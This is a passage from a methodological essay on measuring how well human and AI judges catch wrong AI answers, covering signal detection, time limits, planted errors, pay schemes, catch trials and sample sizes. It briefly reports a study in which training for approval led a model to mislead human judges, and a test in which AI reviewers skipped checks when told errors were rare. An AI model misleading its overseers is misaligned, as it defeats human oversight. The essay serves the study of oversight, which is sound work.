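The model also gives a way to test whether people use an assistant well. If the person's evidence and the checker's are independent, the square of their combined d′ should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. A person with a d′ of 1.6 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should reach 3.0 together. If the pair scores lower, they may be relying on the same clues, or the person may be deferring to the checker. Such tests need many cases. Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 for a test with 100 wrong and 100 right items, which is too large to tell the strict judge from the middle one.

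### Choosing between two answers

In the experiments of Parrish and Khan, judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one. A tendency to say yes has no effect there, because the judge must pick exactly one. The judge can also compare the two answers, which is easier than assessing one alone.

Signal detection theory gives the difference in accuracy between choosing between two answers and judging them one at a time. If a judge forms an independent impression of each answer and picks the better one, the chance of being right is the share of the standard normal curve below d′/√2. If a judge accepts or rejects single answers without leaning either way, the chance is the share below d′/2. With a d′ of 1.4, these are about 84% and 76%.

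Under the same assumptions, the 88% that Khan's judges reached with debate corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, which gives unbiased judges a false-accept rate of about 20% on single answers, not 12%. Judges who lean towards yes would approve more wrong answers. The conversion is rough because the two options in a reading question are not independent, and because a debate needs a second answer to argue for. A supervisor with one answer from an AI often has no rival answer, and if there is one, both may be wrong.

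### What a clock changes

A time limit can make judges worse at telling right from wrong, or simply make them quicker to approve. Suppose that judges without a limit have error rates of 20% in both directions, and that under a limit they approve 40% of wrong answers. Several things could have happened:

| What happened | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 20% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
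| Limit lowered sensitivity | 40% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Limit shifted judges towards yes | 40% | 8% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Judges approved a quarter of the answers unchecked | 40% | 15% | 1.3 | −0.4 |

An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would see the same 40% each time, so the test has to include right answers too, at every time budget. In the last row, a mixture of proper checks and blind approvals looks like a partial loss of ability plus a bias towards accepting. Response times can help to identify this mixture, because blind approvals would tend to cluster in the first few seconds or at the deadline.

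Judges who have become less sensitive probably need more time or better help, but those who only lean towards accepting might do as well as before if the instructions told them to reject when in doubt.

Studies with people have found at least the first of these effects. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people to call 32 news headlines true or false, half of them true. One group had six seconds per headline and the other had no limit. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it, and estimated sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned about equally towards calling headlines false. The limit was mild, since the median answer in an untimed pilot took 6.9 seconds.

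The results in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* are more ambiguous. Sensitivity was lower when people had 2 or 4 seconds to compare faces than when they had 10. At 2 seconds, accuracy fell to 58% for pairs showing different people and hardly changed for pairs showing the same person, which suggests that people became more inclined to say "same". But the difference between the two kinds of pair fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

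Accuracy can also fall when only the bias has changed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Three quarters of the trials included a short or detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, and all included customer reviews that exposed any error. Accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with the detailed ones. The models caught nearly every error in both conditions, but they rejected 60% of the good recommendations with the detailed accounts, up from 39% with none. In many of these rejections, the models wrote that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling the reviews greatly reduced such rejections.

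The study shows how a display can make a judge more suspicious, at least when the judge is a model. Its d′ values, between 2.3 and 2.7, are less reliable than they look. The z of 100% is infinite, so researchers have to adjust perfect scores slightly before calculating d′, and this adjustment greatly affects d′ when a judge catches almost everything.

### Putting a price on each error

Once a supervisor can say how bad each mistake is, the two rates combine into one figure:

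expected cost per answer = s × FA × A + (1 − s) × FR × R

Here s is the share of answers that are wrong, FA and FR are the two error rates, and A and R are the penalties for a false accept and a false reject. If both penalties are one unit, the strict, middle and lenient judges each total 260 units per 1,000 answers. If a false accept counts for five units and a false reject for one, the totals are 500, 980 and 1,220. If those penalties are swapped, the totals are 1,060, 580 and 340, so the lenient judge has the lowest total. Ranking these judges by a single score therefore requires setting the penalties first.

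Chen and colleagues applied the same formula to their models. Per 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed accounts prevented 7 false accepts and caused 105 extra false rejects compared with no account. The accounts were worthwhile only if a false accept was at least 15 times as harmful as a false reject. If only 5% of the recommendations had been bad and the error rates had stayed the same, that threshold would have risen from 15 to about 285.

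### Asking judges how sure they are

A yes or no shows only whether the judge's confidence in an answer was above or below their threshold for accepting it. If judges also state the probability that the answer is right, the experimenter can apply any threshold afterwards. With A and R as defined above, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being right exceeds A / (A + R). If a false accept is five times as bad as a false reject, that threshold is 83%.

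This works only if the stated probabilities are accurate. A judge is *calibrated* if the answers they call 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. When the pooled votes of Bowman's participants reached 99% confidence, they were right only 81% to 88% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. In the invented set, a judge who gave every answer a 40% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in choosing which ones to accept.

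To encourage honest probabilities, an experimenter can use a *proper scoring rule*, under which judges do best on average by stating what they believe. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for saying 70%, compared with 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

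Without the squaring, the same judge could lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. If the penalty were just the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the judge would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty to a judge who is certain and wrong, so experimenters who use it usually don't let judges choose 0% or 100%.

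A model's confidence can also fail to indicate errors. In the restaurant study, Qwen3-Next-80B's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 75.6 and 91.3. A supervisor could send Gemma's low-confidence rejections to a person for a second look, but Qwen's confidence gives almost no indication of which rejections are mistaken.

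### Planting errors

To calculate a false-accept rate, the experimenter has to know which answers are wrong. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors the judges missed. An experimenter can get around this by inserting errors into work that experts have verified. The experimenter then knows how many errors there are and can choose their type and size.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how people judge the scores of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had altered some scores by at least two points and kept 26 alterations that a viewer could verify from the video. They had warned participants that the assistant could be wrong but had not mentioned the alterations.

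If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They rated a planted error lower than a correct score 77% of the time. This figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and it is in effect how often they would pick out the error if shown one of each. The experts therefore look fairly good when measured by AUC but rather poor when measured by the share of errors they caught.

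Experts also did not always change their verdict after spotting an error. They revised their own rating 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct.

The 44% probably makes the experts look better than they are, because they had already scored the videos on their own and could notice when the AI's score was far from theirs. The screening also removed errors that would have required outside knowledge to detect. The gold labels came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments, but the AUC hardly changed when the team used the experts' own blind ratings.

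Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones for other reasons. An edit can clash with the text around it, as when a changed number contradicts the next sentence. People also plant only the errors they can think of. Gan and Gan point out that such a test measures only how well reviewers detect the planted types, so a reviewer who finds every planted sign error may still miss a flawed research design. The size of the errors matters for AI reviewers too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant in scientific papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, and nearly every system caught more as the errors became more blatant, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without a description of the errors' size.

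Planted errors are also often more common than natural ones. In the teaching study, the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores (28%). Of the 86 they left alone, only 6 (7%) were more than a point away from the gold label. A higher share of errors saves money because more of the judging time goes to cases that show whether judges catch errors, but it also changes how judges look for them.

### When errors are rare

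People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to baggage screening and mammography. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did.

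Later work found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Most of the effect comes from bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review two decades of experiments and report that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they say a target is present, while d′ changes little. This is partly reasonable. If 99% of answers are right, a judge who wants to be correct as often as possible should approve almost everything, but a supervisor might care far more about the 1% that are wrong. People may also stop searching sooner when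 targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

In the earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect is strongest when people learn after each trial whether they were right, presumably because they discover how rare the targets are. Without feedback, the effect can shrink or disappear, and in some sorting tasks it reverses and people start to count borderline cases as targets. An oversight study that shows judges the right answer after each question, as Bowman's did, may therefore produce a different bias from one that doesn't.

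A choice between two options hides people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people picked the item in a display that looked most like the target, whether or not there was one. Rare targets were then no harder to find than common ones. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, people missed rare targets again. Debate experiments that always offer one right and one wrong answer therefore can't show how judges would behave with an AI that is nearly always right.

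Planting extra targets reduces misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, followed by feedback, raised the share of the original Ts that people found, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In a second experiment with two targets, the improvement for each target depended on how often the planted targets matched it. The researchers concluded that planting works because people come to expect that particular target more often.

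In oversight, planting errors to measure judges also changes how they judge. Someone who keeps finding planted arithmetic slips will look harder for arithmetic slips, so the measured false-accept rate will be lower than in work without planted errors. An organisation can avoid this mismatch by continuing to plant errors in routine work, as many countries do at airports, where software projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

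Permanently planting errors has limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier experiment, bursts of common targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Planting too many errors can increase false rejects. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes the summary of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target and false alarms went up.

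All of these experiments involved looking for objects or letters, and reading an argument for flaws may work differently. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning judges to sets with different shares of wrong answers, such as 50%, 10% and 2%. The 2% group needs the most judgments, because a thousand of them include only 20 wrong answers. But if the AI that people will supervise is right 98% of the time, a false-accept rate measured on a set where half the answers are wrong could be much too low.

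## Paying judges and keeping their effort steady

A false-accept rate does not show whether judges searched for an error and missed it or never searched. Judges who never search need a reason to start, and a longer time limit may not change what they do.

### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. Jon Krosnick (1991), in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, applied the idea to people answering questionnaires. Answering carefully means working out what the question asks, searching memory, forming a judgment and choosing the option that matches it. People who satisfice rush these steps, or skip the search and the judgment. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard and when the respondent is less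 able or less motivated.

Respondents who satisfice may take the first acceptable option, agree with any statement, or choose at random. A judge who tends to agree will approve an AI's answer if nothing looks wrong, so satisficing probably adds more false accepts than false rejects. A tight time limit also makes the task harder, which could encourage satisficing, according to Krosnick.

A time budget limits how much effort a judge can make, but the judge decides how much of the time to use. Two studies with the same five-minute limit can test very different amounts of checking if judges use four minutes in one study and one minute in the other.

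Judges in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues may have taken shortcuts. For every ten extra words in an argument, they were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the option it supported, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ in length. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points, though quotations may be real evidence. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. This may have been a sensible way to save effort, since they were about as accurate as the judges who read the arguments.

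### What the studies paid

The main timed studies paid judges in quite different ways. The table includes one study not mentioned earlier, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after training that rewarded it for winning approval.

| Study and task | Time limit | Pay | Approximate earnings per hour |
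|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, reading | 90 seconds | $0.15 per judgment, plus $0.40 if right | $16.40 |
| QuALITY, timed | 45 seconds | $2.25 per ten questions, plus $0.20 for each right answer | $17 |
| QuALITY, untimed | none | $6.50 per text of 20 questions, plus $0.50 for each answer that matched the majority | $16 |
| Wen, reading | 3 minutes | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | $45 |
| Wen, programming | 10 minutes | $1 to $9, depending on the verdict and the judge's confidence | $30 |
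| Bowman, reading and exam questions | 5 minutes for reading, none for exams | At least $20 an hour, no bonus | $20 or more |

The hourly figures for Wen's tasks are rough estimates based on a judge who uses the whole time limit, is right half the time and, in the programming task, always claims to be certain.

Pang and colleagues raised pay for the timed task after the first round because workers reported that it took longer than expected. In the untimed task they had no gold label yet, so they paid workers for agreeing with the majority. An overseer who doesn't know the right answers could do the same, but this rewards judges for guessing what others will say, even when the others are likely to be wrong.

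Wen's programming scheme paid $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A judge with no idea whether a program works can expect to earn $5 by choosing full confidence, $3 by choosing 75% and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warned that the scheme was not a proper scoring rule and that readers should not treat the stated confidence as a probability. The scheme rewards overconfidence, but it gives judges much more reason to find the right answer than the other schemes do.

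### When it pays to answer early

Parrish and colleagues kept the flat fee low and the bonus high to discourage guessing. They calculated that a judge who was right 65% of the time and spent 90 seconds on each task would earn 41 cents a task, or $16.40 an hour.

At that rate, 30 seconds of a judge's time is worth about 14 cents. The bonus is 40 cents, so spending another 30 seconds on a question pays only if it raises the chance of being right by at least about 34 percentage points. A judge who is already 70% sure can gain at most 30 points, so they would earn more by answering and moving on to the next question, if one is available.

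The median judge who saw the story, quotations and arguments answered with 33 seconds left, which fits this calculation. But every judge worked under the same pay scheme, so the study cannot show that pay was the cause. The median judge also took 15 seconds longer with the story alone than with quotations, for the same pay, so something besides money affected when people stopped. They may have felt sure, or decided that further searching was useless.

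Wen's reading task gives reason to doubt that pay alone determines how long judges work. Thirty seconds was worth about 38 cents, and a right answer earned $1.50 more than a wrong one, so staying another 30 seconds paid off only if it raised a judge's chance of being right by about 25 percentage points. Yet judges used the full three minutes on average. They had passed a trial of ten judgments and had to write a reason for each verdict, which may have mattered as much as the money. Testing this would require randomly assigning judges to different pay schemes and comparing how long they stayed and how accurate they were.

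A bigger bonus would not necessarily make judges spend longer on each judgment. Suppose judges are paid only a bonus for each right answer. A judge who takes 120 seconds instead of 90 makes a quarter fewer judgments per hour, so a judge who was right 65% of the time has to be right 87% of the time to earn as much per hour. This is true for a bonus of any size, because a larger bonus makes both accuracy and speed more valuable.

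An experimenter can change this by capping the number of judgments each person may do. Time saved is then worth only what the judge could earn or enjoy elsewhere, so a larger bonus gives them more reason to spend longer on each judgment. The experimenter can also deduct as much for a wrong answer as a right one earns. Guessing between two options then earns nothing on average, and the judge who takes 120 seconds needs to be right only 70% of the time to match their earlier earnings. Deductions can leave unlucky people with very little, so this scheme needs a guaranteed minimum payment, which weakens the incentive for anyone who has fallen to it.

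### What bonuses do not fix

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether paying for performance makes people do better in experiments. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied pay and found that the most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped most when extra effort reliably produced better answers, and could lower performance when a problem was too difficult.

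Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied pay on Mechanical Turk, the site that Pang and Parrish later used. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but did not improve their work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt any better paid than the others. The pay structure mattered more than the amount. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for good work raised quality in some tasks, if the bonus was large enough to notice and extra effort could improve the result.

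Where the accuracy-time curve is flat, a bonus could lead judges to spend more time without answering more questions correctly. Bowman and colleagues made a similar point about QuALITY, where the 45-second readers had strong incentives to be right and still could not answer reliably. The researchers reported that their own participants made a serious effort without a bonus and sent pages of questions and comments. But a specialist company had recruited all ten participants, so their effort is weak evidence of how hard hundreds of anonymous workers would try for an hourly wage.

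A bonus for being right requires someone to know the right answer, which a real supervisor usually doesn't. If judges in an experiment earn accuracy bonuses and reviewers in a company earn a salary, the experiment may underestimate the company's errors. A bonus also rewards a right answer however the judge got it, including from a chatbot.

### Catch trials

Like QuALITY's timed task, the single-turn study made about one item in ten a catch trial, an easy item with a known answer.

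Pang and colleagues wrote catch questions meant to be answerable in 45 seconds. One type asked who said a certain line, which a reader could find by searching for the quotation. Workers got 83.8% of the catch questions right, compared with 48.2% of the real ones. The researchers dropped anyone who scored below 50% in a round. Two people did, and both had also fallen short in the untimed task.

The single-turn study reused these questions when judges had only the story. When judges also had quotations or arguments, the researchers made catch trials by attaching obviously irrelevant material from a different question to the wrong option. Once a judge had done five catch trials in one condition, the researchers barred them from further tasks if their accuracy fell below 60%. This removed 6.2% of workers, and the median judge scored 88.9%.

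The 60% rule is slow to remove guessers. A judge who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least three of the first five catch trials right. If the researchers check after every further catch trial, about one guesser in five will still be working after ten. Ten catch trials take about 100 tasks, and guessing earns an average of 35 cents a task, only 6 cents less than careful work. The rule can also remove honest judges. One who normally gets 85% of catch trials right has about a 3% chance of failing the first check.

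Screening judges beforehand helps keep guessers out. In the single-turn study, judges needed a record of at least 5,000 completed tasks with 98% approved, and only 249 of the 400 who took the reading test passed. Workers with such a record also risk damaging it if they work carelessly.

Passing a catch trial shows only that the judge made some effort. A judge can pass nearly all of QuALITY's catch questions by searching for one phrase, and may do no more than that on the real questions. An experimenter could detect this partial effort by including items with known answers that take different times to check, such as 20 seconds, one minute and three minutes. If judges pass the 20-second items and fail the three-minute ones, they are probably stopping early, as long as a separate group with no time limit can answer all of them.

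Removing weak judges also changes what an experiment measures. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for their reading task and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those with very low accuracy and especially those who blindly agreed with the model. This makes the data cleaner, but blind agreement is one way oversight fails in ordinary work, so the remaining judges' error rates apply to supervision by people who have passed such a filter.

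### Practice, tiredness and feedback

During a study, judges learn how to search, but they get tired or bored. These effects can cancel out, so steady average accuracy doesn't prove that effort was steady.

Judges improved with practice in several of these studies. In the single-turn study, among judges who did at least 50 tasks in one condition, most of the improvement came after the first 20, so a short warm-up would not have removed the practice effect. Bowman's participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the assistant. Two of the four on the exam questions and one of the four on the reading questions did not improve.

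Researchers outside AI have long studied tiredness. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A judge who sees mostly good answers for hours is in a similar position, although checking answers is less monotonous.

The simplest precaution is to vary the order of questions, so that each comes early for some judges and late for others. The experimenter can then compare accuracy and time by position in the session. Judges who get faster and stay accurate are probably learning, while those who get faster but less accurate are more likely to be tired or bored. Shorter sessions of equal length in every condition also keep tiredness from favouring one method over another.

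Parrish and colleagues gave judges feedback after each question to help them improve and keep them engaged. Because feedback can also change judges' bias when errors are rare, an experimenter can give it during practice and stop it before the main test.

It also helps to record what judges do, as well as how long they take. A reading task can log searches, clicks on quotations and how much of the story a judge scrolled through. Wen and colleagues counted the tests their programmers wrote. Such records can distinguish a judge who spent three minutes searching from one who spent them looking at another tab, though they don't capture careful reading that involves no clicking.

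### Judges who ask a chatbot

A judge who secretly uses a chatbot can no longer stand in for a weak human overseer. If people in the unassisted group do this, their accuracy goes up and the benefit of the oversight method seems smaller. A time limit does little to prevent this, because pasting a story into a chatbot takes seconds. A judge with five minutes and a bonus at stake has more reason to do it than one with an hour.

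QuALITY and the single-turn study collected their data before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Anyone who repeats them now has to ask how many crowdworkers use chatbots, and estimates vary widely. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite one estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed chatbot use.

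The best recent evidence comes from observing what people did. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They matched the chats to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over the period.

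The heaviest 5% of users, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures suggest that even they had help on only about 6% of their work. But one such person in a study with ten judges could change the result. The risk is probably higher in oversight studies than in the average study. Assistance was more common when a task was longer or better paid, and about half of the assisted submissions included a choice, rating or exact answer, which judges also give.

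Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm 60 cases where the instructions had prohibited AI and a payment decision existed, and the worker was paid in all of them. Their estimate misses chats with other AI services, which about three quarters of the participants used more than once a month. On the other hand, the participants used ChatGPT every week, so they probably rely on it more than the average worker.

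The choice of recruitment site matters because suspected chatbot use can differ greatly between sites. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use in the written answers, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk in some conditions. They could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot, so these figures are estimates.

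Ordinary catch trials don't solve the problem, because a chatbot can pass them. Velutharambath and colleagues report that the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers. These signs don't solve the problem either, because a judge who chooses between A and B leaves no writing to inspect, and a fast answer may come from a fast reader.

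Several precautions help a little:

- Asking people not to use AI. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked seemed to use it, but so few did without the request that the comparison is weak.
- Blocking copy and paste. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which this halved chatbot use on a summarising task. Xu and Malkin found that it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming task, and they dropped people in training whose explanations read like ChatGPT's.
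- Telling workers that a person will assess their work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* found that this also reduced chatbot use.
- Using a check that software finds hard. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check and only 17% of AI agents did. This detects agents that work alone, but not a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot the real question.

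Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers by their record across many studies, because a small number of people account for most of the assistance. For an oversight study with a few dozen judges, it may be simpler to supervise the sessions in a room or over a shared screen. The person-hours should then include the supervisors' time.

### Judges who think errors are rare

How hard a judge looks also depends on how likely an error seems. Lijo modelled this in *Counting the Bandages*. A reviewer checks an AI's draft that has an error with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The best time to spend checking is then:

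checking time = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

If q, the chance that a draft contains an error, is below q₀, the reviewer should not check it. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q₀ is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about 6 minutes on a draft with a 3% chance of an error and about 18 minutes on one with a 30% chance.

The formula also shows why a paid judge may check less than a supervisor would want. In the single-turn study, a judge who missed an error lost the 40-cent bonus, about a minute and a half of pay, and judges don't repair errors. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, q₀ is above 100%, and checking is never worth the judge's time. A supervisor who might lose ten hours to a missed error would want a careful check.

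Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment with only AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from companies' quarterly reports, and Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

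In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, all 40 reviews included lookups, and no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Using the values set in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to missed errors equivalent to about 135 minutes.

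Every review that looked up a figure exposing the error corrected it, so the only reviews that missed the error were those that didn't look one up. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

Skipping the lookups was a reasonable choice under the reviewer's instructions, not laziness. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes and a full check takes 27, so making no lookups was better than checking everything. People might behave differently, because they rarely have such exact figures and may check out of habit or pride. The test also covered only one model and a small number of reviews, and Lijo says it is not direct evidence about people.

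The result suggests that anyone running a study with human judges should decide carefully what to tell them about the AI. Bowman's warning that the assistant would often be wrong may have made participants check harder than users of a trusted product would. An experimenter could measure this effect by randomly assigning judges to sets with different shares of wrong answers, as in a test of rare errors, and telling each group the true rate. Comparing the groups' searches, time used and verdicts would show whether judges who expect few errors stop looking or just find errors harder to spot.

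## How many judges and questions a result needs

Even with random assignment, an experiment provides little evidence if its groups are too small, and you can't tell whether they are from the number of verdicts alone. A thousand verdicts from ten people are much weaker evidence than a thousand from two hundred.

### A worked sample size

Suppose an experimenter hopes that a new oversight method will lower the false-accept rate from 40% to 30%. One group of judges uses the old method and another uses the new one. By convention, the study should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real (the power). Each group then has to judge about this many wrong answers:

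n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. Telling 30% from 35% would take about 1,370.

The formula assumes that every verdict is independent, but some judges approve more readily than others, so verdicts from the same judge are correlated. If the average false-accept rate is 30%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that judges' own rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Roughly a third of judges would then have rates below 20% or above 40%.

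The *design effect* is the factor by which this raises the sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong answers each judge sees and ρ is the correlation. If each judge sees 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, the design effect for the false-accept rate is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs 688 verdicts on wrong answers, or about 1,380 verdicts including those on right answers. At 3 minutes each, that is 69 person-hours per group and 138 for the study.

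An experimenter who ignored the correlation and stopped at 353 wrong answers would have about a 52% chance of detecting the difference, not 80%. With a design effect of 1.95, pooling the verdicts and testing them as if they were independent would also raise the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 16%.

Asking each judge for more verdicts helps less and less:

| Wrong answers per judge | Design effect | Judges per group | Verdicts per group | Hours of judging | Hours including 1 hour of training per judge |
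|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 85 | 850 | 42 | 127 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 51 | 1,020 | 51 | 102 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 34 | 1,380 | 69 | 103 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 24 | 2,440 | 122 | 146 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 21 | 4,200 | 210 | 231 |

At this correlation, one judge's verdicts never provide more information than 20 independent verdicts, no matter how long the judge works. The study therefore needs about 18 judges per group, even if each judges thousands of answers.

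Having every judge use both methods takes less time, because a judge's leniency cancels out to the extent that it carries over from one method to the other. If it carried over completely, the whole study would take about 67 hours instead of 138. If half of the correlation carried over, it would take about 100. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, the correlation between judges' accuracy in two conditions was as low as 0.15 for one pair, although scores based on few tasks are noisy, which would make the correlation look lower than it is.

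### Questions vary too

The 688 verdicts above are on 688 different wrong answers. If several judges assess each answer, their verdicts are also correlated, because some errors are easier to spot than others. This adds roughly (k − 1) × ρ_q to the design effect, where k is the number of judges per answer and ρ_q is the correlation between their verdicts. With three judges per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect rises from 1.95 to 2.35, and each group needs 830 verdicts on wrong answers.

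Sharing answers can still save time, because those 830 verdicts need only 277 wrong answers. If each gold label takes three experts 30 minutes, as in the invented ledger, the experimenter spends about 14 more hours on judging per group and saves over 600 hours on gold labels. Using the same answers for both methods also cancels much of the difference in difficulty.

### The mixed-effects model

The usual way to analyse such data is a *mixed-effects model*. For verdicts on wrong answers, a simple one is:

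log-odds of accepting = baseline + effect of the method + judge's leniency + answer's persuasiveness

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which effects can add up without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. The baseline and the method are *fixed effects*, the quantities the experimenter wants to estimate. The judge and the answer are *random effects*, meaning the model treats the judges and answers in the experiment as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Its margin of error therefore accounts for how the result might have differed with other judges and other questions.

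A fuller version of the model allows the method's benefit to vary between judges. The experimenter needs this version if every judge uses both methods, because otherwise a large benefit to two or three judges can look like a benefit to judges in general. A second model, fitted to the right answers, gives the false-reject rate.

Ignoring differences between judges can change a paper's conclusions. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label the same material differently, reanalysed the POPQUORN ratings. The original analysis had allowed for differences between items but not between annotators. When the new paper added a random effect for annotators, every significant effect disappeared. An oversight study that gives each judge only one method risks the same mistake, because the method then varies only between judges, so forty verdicts from one judge don't count as forty independent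 tests of it.

A simpler remedy is to calculate one score per judge and compare the scores. To check their comparison of a model before and after training, Wen and colleagues calculated each judge's error rate on both versions and ran a paired t-test to see whether the average change could be due to chance. The p-values were 0.003 for each of two reading experiments and 0.049 for programming. This method accounts for differences between judges but not between questions.

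### Planning by simulation

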